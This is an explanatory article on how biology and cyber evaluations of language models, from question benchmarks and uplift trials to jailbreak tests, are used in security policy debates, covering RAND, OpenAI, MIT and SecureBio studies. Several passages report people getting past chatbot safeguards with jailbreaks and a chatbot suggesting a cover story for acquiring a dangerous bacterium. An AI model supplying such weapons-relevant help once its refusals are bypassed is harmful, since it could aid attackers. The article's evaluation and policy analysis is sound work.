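# How biology and cyber test results of AI models are used in security policy arguments

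## What the tests measure and what a security claim needs

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers and a few government bodies test them for abilities that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Since 2023, officials, legislators, think tanks and companies have cited the results in security policy arguments about whether a government should check models before release, whether a developer may publish a model's files for anyone to download, whether firms that sell synthetic DNA must screen their orders, and which countries may buy advanced chips. The EU's AI Act now requires evaluations of the most capable models, and California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report safety evaluations publicly (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*).

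Some tests come much closer than others to the harm people worry about, and the closer a test comes, the stronger the security claim its result can support.

### Five kinds of evidence

Question benchmarks are the cheapest tests to run, and what they measure is the furthest from real harm. Testers give a model a fixed set of questions and report the share it answers correctly, often next to the share that human experts got right. A prominent example is the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says part of the appeal of benchmarks is that testers can repeat them and compare the results across models and over time. But benchmarks don't test whether a user could think of the right question, notice a wrong answer or do anything with a right one.

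Small choices in test design also change the score. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, under which developers would state the number and format of the questions, who the human experts were, and what score would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability. They cite OpenAI, which rewrote a multiple-choice benchmark on laboratory procedures as open-ended questions for its o3 model, to make the test harder and more realistic. The change may well improve the test, but a reader who doesn't know about it will compare the score with those from the multiple-choice version.

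METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, observes that until recently companies could cite biology scores below those of experts to help rule out risks. That was a fair use of a benchmark, provided the testers had elicited the model's best performance, because a model that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to teach anyone much. But a model that scores well may help a real person a lot or hardly at all.

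Uplift studies measure how much a model helps people with a task. Researchers give one group a model and another group only the tools it would otherwise use, usually the internet, and compare how well they do. If researchers assign people to the groups at random, the study is a randomised controlled trial. In written studies, participants write a plan or answer questions about some stage of an attack, and specialists grade the text. The grades can show whether AI improved the text, but not whether the participant could carry out the plan. In biology, that depends heavily on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Published accounts also often lack detail. One of the 16 practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that companies' reports often do not reveal whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they sat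 an exam or planned an operation.

A wet-lab study makes the same comparison in a laboratory, where people handle real cells, DNA and reagents, and researchers score which steps they complete. This captures tacit knowledge, at least for the procedure chosen. It doesn't test whether someone would want to carry out an attack, or could obtain a dangerous agent, avoid the police and release the agent. The participants are volunteers, with motives and constraints unlike an attacker's. METR says nobody yet knows whether such trials over- or underestimate AI's real-world effect. Either seems possible, because volunteers get a free working laboratory but have less reason to persist. The trials are also slow. Four new frontier models, meaning those at the leading edge of ability, came out during the biology trial behind METR's article, while a company typically has days or a few weeks between finishing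 a model and planning its release.

In most hacking exercises, the model acts on its own, without a volunteer. In a capture-the-flag exercise (CTF), testers give it a deliberately vulnerable system with a string of text hidden inside, and the model scores if it finds the string. A cyber range is a simulated network on which the model must carry out several steps in sequence, and testers measure how far it gets. Because much of a cyberattack happens on computers, completing a range is far closer to carrying out a real attack than answering virology questions is to carrying out a biological one. But the exercise leaves out whatever its designers did not build, which may include the staff who would notice an intruder. A practitioner working on a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues, "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?" *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging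 Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) also points out that a defender can't tell from a high score on one type of CTF which protection to buy or which emergency procedure to rewrite.

Observed misuse is the evidence closest to harm. Analysts collect incidents and usage records, then count and classify them. Rodriguez and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from over 20 countries. Much of what they list is ordinary technical help, such as looking up published software flaws or making a fraudulent business email more persuasive. Such records miss undetected misuse, including anything done with a model running on the attacker's own machine. They also lack a comparison group, so they rarely show whether the attacker would have succeeded without AI. For a rare catastrophe, this evidence comes too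 late to inform decisions about prevention.

Refusal and jailbreak tests measure a model's safeguards rather than its capabilities. Testers send a model harmful requests and count how often it declines, or they look for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets it to answer a request it was trained to refuse. Two models with identical knowledge can have very different refusal rates. The distinction matters most for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, run and modify. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research organisation RAND, reports that her team tested several such models and found that their capabilities were comparable to those of frontier models and that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. A high refusal rate for an open-weight model at release therefore applies only to the model's default setting.

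Confusing the two measurements misleads in both directions. If testers measure ability with the safeguards switched on, the model looks less dangerous than it will be once someone finds a jailbreak, as McCaslin and colleagues warn. But a model that complies is not necessarily useful. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) put realistic hacking questions to the leading models of the time. The models complied at high rates, but their answers were only moderately accurate.

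### Uplift, marginal risk and the comparison group

Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise use, but definitions vary. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that some authors count any gain in human performance, that the UK's AI safety institute uses the term for harmful tasks carried out by bad actors, and that OpenAI, which rarely used the term, meant the difference between one version of a model and the next. The useful definition for security purposes is the one in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026): the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. Testers still need to specify the attacker. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) suggests that uplift for a lone,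 low-skilled actor might be defined as completing the procedure with poor reagents and no new equipment, a measure that would not suit a state programme.

How much an AI model appears to help depends on the comparison group. In an invented study, 2 of 50 people with a textbook complete a task, compared with 5 of 50 with the internet, 8 of 50 with an AI model, and 30 of 50 trained experts. An official could truthfully say that AI quadruples success compared with a textbook. A sceptic could say that it adds three successes in fifty compared with the internet, or that people with AI still do about a quarter as well as experts. For a claim about what a new model changes, the internet group is normally the right comparison, because an attacker already has the internet. But an internet-only group is becoming hard to run because AI tools are now built into everyday software. One practitioner told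 Paskov and colleagues to expect far more cheating than in a drug trial, where the control group usually cannot get the drug.

The same invented numbers illustrate what a null result means. The risk ratio, which is the success rate with AI divided by the rate in the internet group without it, is 1.6. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. Here it runs from roughly 0.56 to 4.6, so the data are compatible with both a model that nearly halves people's success rate and one that more than quadruples it. Because the range includes 1, which means equal success rates, the researchers would report "no significant difference". With ten times as many people and the same success rates, the range would be about 1.15 to 2.2, and they would report a significant effect.

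"No significant difference" can mean that AI did not help or that the study was too small to tell, and only the width of the confidence interval distinguishes the two. Small studies are common. Among the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, the median sample was 110 people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also proposes a much stricter statistical bar than usual for new claims of an effect. A stricter bar reduces false alarms, but studies of this size would then miss more real effects, and in security a missed effect may be the more harmful mistake.

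Marginal risk extends the idea of uplift from a task to society: it is the risk that a model adds beyond what existing tools and published information already make possible. The standard account comes from the debate over open-weight models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for anyone who claims that releasing such a model is dangerous:

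1. Name the threat, including who the attacker is and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Give evidence of what open models add to that risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They then checked seven published analyses of misuse and found six of them incomplete. They noted that the six studies could not on their own show an increased risk, but were not necessarily wrong. In their own preliminary analyses, they judged that the added risk from open models was considerable for fake sexual images of real people, but low at that time for automated searches for software flaws.

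*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues found no studies of the marginal risk from models trained specifically on biological data.

A weakness of the concept, though, is that the baseline moves. If each release adds 10% to the risk left by the one before (again an invented figure), every developer can say that its own model changes little, yet after ten releases the risk has grown by about 160%. One practitioner in Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem. Comparing each model with a fixed reference point, such as the tools available in a specified year, would avoid this problem but would no longer measure what one more release changes.

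### Why one step is not the whole attack

Guerra, writing for RAND, describes getting information out of a model as one small step on a long pathway. An attacker must still obtain materials, build and test an agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Suppose an attack needs four independent steps, with chances of success of 0.5, 0.9, 0.05 and 0.5. Multiplying these gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds. All the numbers in the table are invented.

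| Invented case | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Whole attack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.125% | |
| AI makes the easy step certain | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.25% | +11% |
| AI doubles the chance at the hard step | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 2.25% | +100% |
| AI helps a little everywhere | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 2.05% | +82% |

Raising the chance of success at one step from p to q multiplies the total by q/p. Since no chance exceeds 1, help with that step can multiply the total by at most 1/p. That maximum is 1.11 for the step at 0.9 and 20 for the step at 0.05. A model with a perfect score on questions about step 2 could therefore barely change the danger, while a model with a mediocre score on step 3 might double it. Telling which case applies requires separate knowledge of where attackers fail, because the score doesn't measure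 that.

The last row is a reason for caution, because small gains at every step multiply, and a study of any single step would probably be too small to detect them. Treating the steps as independent is also a simplification, since a person who is good at one step is likely to be good at others, and a person who fails can often try again. The table doesn't include the number of attempts either. If AI persuaded twice as many people to try, the expected number of successful attacks would double even if no one's skill changed.

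Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, used a chain of this type to study which attackers matter most. In their model, when an attack requires many independent steps, the likely perpetrator is highly capable, even though weaker actors are far more numerous. As the number of necessary steps falls, weaker actors quickly become the more likely source. On that model, an AI system that removed steps altogether would shift the danger towards amateurs.

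Phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to steal passwords or money, may be a real case of AI helping with a step that was already easy. Language models write fluent phishing emails, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no sign of a surge in the early figures after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase from 2022 to 2023. An industry monitoring group saw attacks rise gradually until March 2023 and then drop suddenly, which it attributed to the closure of a service that provided free internet domain names. If losing free domains affected phishing more than gaining language models did, writing was probably never the bottleneck. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also allow that criminals may have been slow to adopt the new tools, and the figures end too early to rule this out.

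### Three inferences

An argument that starts from a test result and ends in a security policy usually makes three inferences, and each needs its own evidence.

A security argument first infers from a model's high score that a person using the model will also do well. An uplift study with a sensible comparison group can support this inference, but a benchmark cannot. Even an uplift study only describes how people perform at the time of the study. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice with AI may show little uplift but might succeed after six months of practice. A law or a release decision has to cover those later months, so it rests partly on a forecast that no trial has tested.

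Inferring a completed attack from test performance requires assumptions about the other steps in the attack and about who is attempting it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda divide risk assessment, as is usual, into hazard, frequency and consequence, and object that a capability test identifies a hazard and covers only part of the frequency. People who play down the danger make the same inference in the opposite direction, but finding no uplift on one route to a weapon does not rule out uplift on others, as one practitioner reminded Paskov and colleagues.

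The next step, from risk to a particular control, tends to get the least attention. Even if the risk is real and large, it might be better to screen DNA orders or spend the money on detecting outbreaks early than to restrict models. Guerra's team at RAND recommends using all of these layers together, arguing that safeguards on a model might stop a lone actor but would not slow a sophisticated state with a weapons programme. Kapoor and colleagues say their own framework can't be used to decide whether to release a model, because it provides no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of release or the downsides of holding back.

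## The 2023 warnings and the first controlled studies

The US government added biological weapons risks to its AI policy in October 2023. The first two studies to compare people who had a chatbot with people who had only the internet came out three months later, within a week of each other. Neither reported a statistically significant difference between the groups. Before these studies, the debate relied on expert impressions, a classroom exercise and one company's unpublished research.

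### Warnings without a comparison group

OpenAI invited outside specialists to probe early versions of GPT-4 before releasing the model in March 2023. One of them, the weapons-proliferation researcher Lauren Kahn, found the detail of its answers "a little bit novel" but not alarming. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023), nobody rigorously tested whether GPT-4 was faster than other ways of finding the same information.

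Three months later, a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) called Safeguarding the Future produced a much more worrying result. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes how students and instructors without a scientific background split into three groups of three or four. For one hour they asked chatbots, including GPT-4 and some open-source models, how someone might choose, design and acquire an agent likely to cause a pandemic. By the end, the chatbots had named four candidate viruses, pointed to published protocols and explained that not every company selling synthetic DNA screens its orders. Two groups got past occasional refusals with jailbreaks they had found online, and the third met no refusals.

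The exercise had no control group working without a chatbot, and because the students could also use search engines on their own devices, it is hard to tell which findings came from the chatbots. The participants had already heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics. Nobody scored the answers against a standard, and the paper relies on what each group reported at the end of the hour. Soice and colleagues call it a qualitative classroom exercise and "not a rigorous set" of experiments. They also concede that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic, which they attribute mostly to how little the public knows about which viruses would work.

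Their abstract goes much further, predicting that language models will make pandemic agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identify them, even to people with little or no laboratory training. An hour of conversation can't test that prediction, because it involved no laboratory work. The paper proposed third-party testing of models before release, removing a small set of dangerous publications from training data, and screening all orders for synthetic DNA. The case for screening depends least on the exercise, because screening would stop a dangerous order whether the buyer had learned what to order from a chatbot or from a journal.

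Later papers cited the exercise for different purposes. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, list it among the concerns behind their study for RAND. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) cites it as evidence that models can share this kind of information, but adds that nobody had established whether they made it easier to get than the internet did. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) also lists it in its references. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), published in the same month as the MIT paper, had already called it an open question whether the models of the day taught better than a search engine. It gave reasons why a chatbot might, such as pointing out things the user didn't know to ask about.

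### Amodei's forecast

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, testified before a Senate subcommittee in July 2023. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (Amodei, 2023) says that some steps in using biology to cause harm require knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic and a group of biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether models could supply that knowledge. Amodei said the models of the time could fill in some of the steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, he saw a substantial risk that, without appropriate guardrails, models would supply "all the missing pieces" within two to three years, giving far more people the technical means for a large-scale attack.

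Amodei described the six-month study only in outline. He offered senators a private briefing and said that the officials and research institutes Anthropic had already briefed all found the results disquieting. There are good reasons to keep such work confidential, but outsiders couldn't tell how many experts took part, what they asked, or whether anyone had tried the same questions in a search engine. They had to trust the word of a company with a stake in the outcome.

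The published numbers behind the extrapolation measured what goes into AI models rather than what the models can do. Amodei told the senators that the power of an AI system is roughly the product of the number of chips used to train it, which was growing two- to fivefold a year; the speed of those chips, which doubled every one to two years; and the efficiency of the algorithms, which doubled every year. Together, these give growth of about 6 to 20 times a year, or about 32 to 8,000 times over two to three years. The testimony has no formula for converting that growth into the number of missing steps a model could supply. The "straightforward extrapolation," as Amodei called it, was an expert's judgement about how quickly abilities would continue to grow as inputs grew.

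The forecast lost its qualifications as people repeated it. The spoken version, as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, moves from the missing pieces to "many more actors" carrying out attacks and omits the condition about guardrails. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* gave only the short end of the range, "as little as two years". TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI that could cause human extinction* (2023) reported that senators of both parties expressed alarm.

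Amodei asked Congress to require safety tests before release, secure the supply of advanced chips, and fund research on measurement. He also told the senators that the science of testing AI systems was in its infancy, so his forecast, though drawn from existing tests, was equally an argument for building better ones.

### The executive order and RAND's interim report

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Mouton and colleagues summarize it as requiring companies deploying the most advanced AI tools to test that nobody could use them to produce biological or nuclear weapons, and to report the findings to the government, though not to the public. Gizmodo quotes the White House's concern that AI could "substantially lower the barrier for entry" to such weapons. The order set the reporting threshold at 10^26 computing operations in training for general models and 10^23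 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also called for screening of synthetic DNA bought with federal research money and for a study of open-weight models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

It mostly asked companies for information, and did not ban any model or set a maximum test score. This seems a fair response when the public evidence consists of a classroom exercise and a summary of confidential research.

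Two weeks before the order, RAND had published an interim report on a study. It gave examples of what researchers posing as attackers had obtained from chatbots, but no scores comparing them with people who had only the internet. Dark Reading's *Chatbot Offers Roadmap for How to Conduct a Bio Weapons Attack* (2023) called the report "alarming" and said that jailbroken models could give accurate, in-depth instructions for large-scale attacks.

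The final report, in January 2024, reprinted several such exchanges, including one in which a chatbot suggested a cover story for acquiring a dangerous bacterium. Mouton and colleagues called these outputs "unfortunate" and judged that they generally mirrored what anyone could already find online. The press in October had only the transcripts, which are much more frightening on their own than next to a public health agency's web page on the same subject.

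### RAND's red-team study

For the full study, RAND recruited 15 teams of three and asked each to plan a biological attack in the role of a hostile group, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. Twelve of the teams made up the main comparison. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two also had one of two chatbots, which RAND did not name. Researchers assigned the teams at random. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per member, compared with one hour at MIT.

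Four biology experts scored the written plans for biological feasibility, and four security experts scored them for operational feasibility, both on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The experts met for two days to debate their differences before settling on final scores. RAND combined the two scores by taking the square root of their product, which gives uneven plans a lower result than a simple average would. For example, scores of 5 and 1 combine to 2.2, while 3 and 3 combine to 3.

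The teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and those with a chatbot averaged 3.30. If chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). No plan reached the range that RAND labelled satisfactory.

Twelve teams is a small sample. Mouton and colleagues estimate that they could have detected a difference of about one point, and that they would have needed ten times as many teams to detect a difference of 0.22 points. Their published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with AI to about 0.8 points better. This is consistent with a chatbot raising an average plan from 3.5 to 4.3, though a plan that scored 4.3 would still have multiple flaws by RAND's scale.

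The results of three extra teams suggest that the people mattered more than the software. Two teams had operational experience and a chatbot but knew little about biology or AI, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third, whose members were skilled at jailbreaking, scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. But according to the chat logs, its members did well mainly by reading the academic literature. The four experts who scored its plan also did not hold the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

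Safeguards also make the result harder to interpret. One of the two chatbots refused so many questions that its users went back to Google. To that extent, the study measured how companies had restricted their models in the summer of 2023 more than what the models knew. RAND did not test models without safeguards or models trained further for the purpose.

The report's conclusion is stronger in its key findings than in its closing pages. In the key findings, planning a biological attack "currently lies beyond" what language models can assist with. In the closing pages, the results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk", which is much closer to what twelve teams can show. Matthew Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, also thought that RAND may have overstated its result, since the teams had only written plans and RAND had announced that language models do not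 increase the risk of an attack by a non-state group.

### OpenAI's GPT-4 study

OpenAI's study, published on 31 January 2024, had more participants and much shorter tasks. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the other half could also use GPT-4. In a supervised session of up to five hours, each person worked alone on five research tasks, one for each stage from choosing an agent to releasing it.

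Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the tasks and the marking schemes, and its experts graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. Two of RAND's eight judges also came from Gryphon, so the two studies were a little less independent of each other than they look.

On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on average than experts without it, and students 0.25 points higher. The gains in completeness were 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI suspected that part of this came from writing style, because a model produces long, detailed answers while a person searching the web doesn't write down everything they find. GPT-4 saved neither group any time. OpenAI called the result "at most a mild uplift" and reported that none of the differences were statistically significant.

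| | RAND | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 15 teams of three, 12 of them in the main comparison | 50 experts and 50 students, working alone |
| Time allowed | Up to 80 hours each over seven weeks | Up to five hours |
| Task | One complete written attack plan | Five separate research tasks |
| AI model | Two unnamed chatbots with safeguards | GPT-4, without refusals for experts, with safeguards for students |
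| Main result | 3.30 with AI, 3.52 without, out of 9 | Accuracy up 0.88 for experts and 0.25 for students, out of 10 |
| Significance | p = 0.64 | Not significant after correction |

The OpenAI figures don't establish that AI helps experts more than beginners, because the two groups used different versions of GPT-4. The experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards. OpenAI understandably restricted access to the research version for security reasons, but as a result nobody tested beginners with an unrestricted model, the case the 2023 warnings were mostly about.

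### The dispute over the correction

OpenAI tested each task, measure and group separately, which raised the chance of a false positive. At the usual 5% threshold, ten independent tests have about a 40% chance of producing at least one. The Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, so with ten tests each result would have to meet a threshold of 0.5%. None of OpenAI's results met the corrected threshold. OpenAI noted in a footnote that if it had tested only total accuracy, it would not have needed the correction and the difference would have been significant.

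Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, thought the footnote showed that OpenAI had under-reported the risk, probably by accident. He argued that the correction is meant for studies in which a researcher tries dozens of comparisons and reports whichever one turns out to be significant. In his view, OpenAI had one obvious question, whether access to a language model makes people more accurate, and a single test of that question gave a significant result. He also pointed out that a null result in groups of 25 could never have shown that GPT-4 was harmless.

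Marcus seems to be right on the main point. Total accuracy is the natural thing to test, and a correction that makes effects harder to find is an odd choice for a study meant as an early warning. But OpenAI recorded five measures, and a critic who chooses accuracy after seeing the results regains some of the freedom to pick a favorable measure that the correction takes away. Marcus's own remedy, a larger group of experts and one test announced in advance, would address this problem.

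His supporting arguments are weaker. Experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and he likened this to five coins all landing heads, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 people did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 group happened to contain stronger biologists, it would tend to score higher on every task. He also noted that four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a high score on one of the tasks, against one of 25 without it. If five successes fell at random among 50 people, a split at least that favourable to the GPT-4 group would occur about 17% of the time.

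OpenAI had conceded part of Marcus's objection before he made it, warning in the study that standard methods guard against false alarms rather than missed effects. Walsh reviewed the dispute in March 2024 and agreed that the result would have been significant without the correction, but treated neither study as conclusive.

Even if the 0.88-point gain on a written exercise were statistically certain, it would still be unclear whether it mattered to anyone's safety. OpenAI said it did not know how large an increase in access to information would be dangerous. Its researchers had been surprised by how much step-by-step material was already online, and they suspected that the real obstacles were laboratory access and practical expertise. If so, the gain in finding information would improve a step that was already fairly easy.

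### The argument over open-weight models

Both results came out during a debate over whether companies should be free to release open-weight models. The null results fitted the marginal-risk argument for open release, which holds that if a chatbot adds nothing to what the web already offers, publishing one adds no risk either. The education company DeepLearning.AI summarised OpenAI's study in *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* as showing "negligible additional risk". This summary omits the uncertainty OpenAI expressed and treats a statistically non-significant result as if it were a measured effect of roughly zero.

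People who wanted controls could draw on the same two studies. RAND had tested chatbots with their safeguards on, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove those safeguards. Only OpenAI's experts had used an unrestricted model, and they showed the larger gain. Marcus asked whether open models might be more useful to bad actors than commercial ones with guardrails, and answered that nobody knew. Mouton and colleagues thought unrestricted models might be less capable for the time being, but later ones could be both more proficient and less restricted. DailyAI quoted Mouton as saying that the failure of current models to close the knowledge gap "doesn't preclude the possibility" that future ones would.

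The studies gave modest support for releasing the models of 2023 openly. Even biologists using GPT-4 without its refusals gained less than one point on a ten-point scale. But a company can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a decision to publish also has to allow for what users will do with the model years later, after more training and with better tools, which neither study examined.

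Executive Order 14110 had assigned this question to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy. In its July 2024 report on open-weight models, the NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting them at that time but did not rule out restrictions in the future. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence and to prepare to act if the risks grew. Two small null results can support about that much, since they gave no grounds for a ban but could not show that future models would be safe.

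### When the forecast came due

The two to three years in Amodei's warning ended between July 2025 and July 2026. By July 2025, researchers had begun to move from assessing models' written answers towards laboratory work. Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues (2024) report in *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* that from July 2024 scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory were assessing how well GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, could help people with standard experimental tasks such as maintaining cells.

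AI companies were still making forecasts in June 2025, a month before the two-year mark. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the "high" risk level in its safety framework, and Fortune (2025) reported that the concern was greatest for users with little or no scientific training. This was close to what Amodei had predicted, but it was also a forecast about models OpenAI had yet to release. OpenAI wrote in a post on its preparations that it was not acceptable to "wait and see" whether a biological event occurred before deciding on safeguards, a position that allows a company to act without first proving uplift.

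RAND later published a very different view from its 2024 finding. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that current models raise the danger, and that assessments relying on tacit knowledge and inadequate benchmarks may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His case is good evidence that a determined amateur can sometimes acquire practical skill alone, but it can't show how much a chatbot would add, because he did it more than a decade before chatbots.

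A direct test of the forecast would give beginners an unrestricted model and a laboratory, and check whether they could complete steps they previously could not. Results from the first large randomised trial of novices in a laboratory did not appear until 2026, the third year of the forecast, and the trial used models from mid-2025. Amodei's condition about guardrails also makes his prediction harder to assess. Developers did add safeguards, so three years without an AI-assisted attack would not prove him wrong.

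## The virology troubleshooting test

SecureBio, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts that works to prevent pandemics, published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in April 2025 with the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. Jasper Götting and colleagues wrote the paper. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1%. The result soon circulated as "AI outperforms virologists" and appeared in a congressional hearing and in companies' safety documents. The result is striking, but the study tested only how well the virologists and models answered questions, not whether they could carry out experiments.

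### How SecureBio built and marked the test

SecureBio chose to test troubleshooting because a quiz on textbook facts cannot measure practical expertise, which OpenAI's researchers suspected was one of the real obstacles to making a biological weapon. Troubleshooting means working out why an experiment failed and what to try next, and virologists learn much of it from experience and from each other.

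SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Each had at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was almost six years. Other experts reviewed and edited every question, and the writers and reviewers did not know each other's identities. SecureBio then removed any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 221 questions with an image and 101 with text only, 322 in total. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) gives the number of virologists as 57, which may exclude those whose questions were all removed.

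Seth Donoughe, a SecureBio scientist and co-author of the paper, described one type of question to TIME. The test-taker is told that a researcher has been growing a virus in cells under stated conditions and that something has gone wrong, and must identify the most likely cause from limited information.

In the multiple-response format that SecureBio describes in its testing reports, a model must select all the correct answers to a question to get any credit. This lowers everyone's score and can also widen the gaps between scores. Suppose each question had five statements to judge true or false, and each judgement were independent. Someone who judged 74% of the statements correctly would get about 22% of the questions entirely right (0.74 to the fifth power), and someone who judged 85% correctly would get about 44%. The real questions are less uniform, but the example shows how one score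 can be double another even when the difference in underlying knowledge is much smaller.

SecureBio gave each expert questions tailored to the specialties that person had named. The experts could use the internet, and according to AI Frontiers they did not see questions they had helped to write or review. These are favourable conditions for a virologist, except that each expert worked alone, while a virologist with a failed experiment would normally ask a colleague.

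### The scores

o3 answered the whole test, while each expert answered a different part of it, so o3's score of 43.8% and the experts' average of 22.1% are not quite comparable. SecureBio therefore also compared o3 with each expert on that expert's own questions, and o3 did better than 94% of them. The Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* puts the number of experts at three dozen, which means o3 outscored about 34 of them.

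Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was the first model to beat the median virologist on the test. It was released in February 2024, 14 months before the paper came out, so models had reached this level well before anyone measured it. Scores have continued to rise.

| Who answered | Date | Score | Share of experts outscored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists, average | Published April 2025 | 22.1% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 version | 33.6% | 75% |
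| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Published April 2025 | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | Released April 2025 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5, before release | Tested April 2026 | 52.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Released June 2026 | about 54% | 100% |

The last row comes from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* and gives the score for the model tested without Codex, OpenAI's coding software. For the period between the last two rows, TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, an unofficial tracker, lists a score of 48% for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

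Scores from different sources don't always refer to the same questions, so a higher score may not indicate progress. The Hindustan Times reported 55% to 61% for the latest models in 2026, somewhat above SecureBio's own figures, but didn't specify which version of the test the models took. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses only the text questions from a 279-question version, on which experts averaged 21.1%.

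Each answer key is what a few virologists agreed was right, and SecureBio concluded from the experts' low average that individual experts were worse than it had expected at identifying that consensus. Its explanation is that a model trained on a whole field's papers and forums has absorbed something like the wisdom of the crowd. That is plausible, and such a model would be useful to someone stuck on a laboratory problem. But specialists with internet access missed most of the questions in their own field, so some of the keys may also be debatable. SecureBio noticed a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the key, and wondered how to measure progress once expert knowledge is no longer a reliable standard.

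### What a high score leaves out

A person can know what went wrong with an experiment and still lack the physical skill to do it properly. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) call this skill somatic tacit knowledge and note that question tests generally don't measure it. The VCT covers the part of tacit knowledge that people can put into words or recognise in a picture. Ho and Berg suspect sceptics somewhat overstate the importance of the physical part, since virologists discussing the risks of synthetic viruses don't treat it as the main bottleneck. They think only laboratory trials could settle how important it is.

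The people who wrote the test questions had also already noticed the problem, chosen the relevant details and often taken a usable picture. A beginner may be unable to do any of these things. SecureBio acknowledges that asking such detailed questions takes considerable expertise, but argues that tutorials, manuals and the same AI models can bring people to the point where they get stuck. This is reasonable, but the test provides no evidence for it. When researchers at the company Scale AI later gave novices a model to use on the VCT, the novices scored 28%, about half of what the best models scored on their own.

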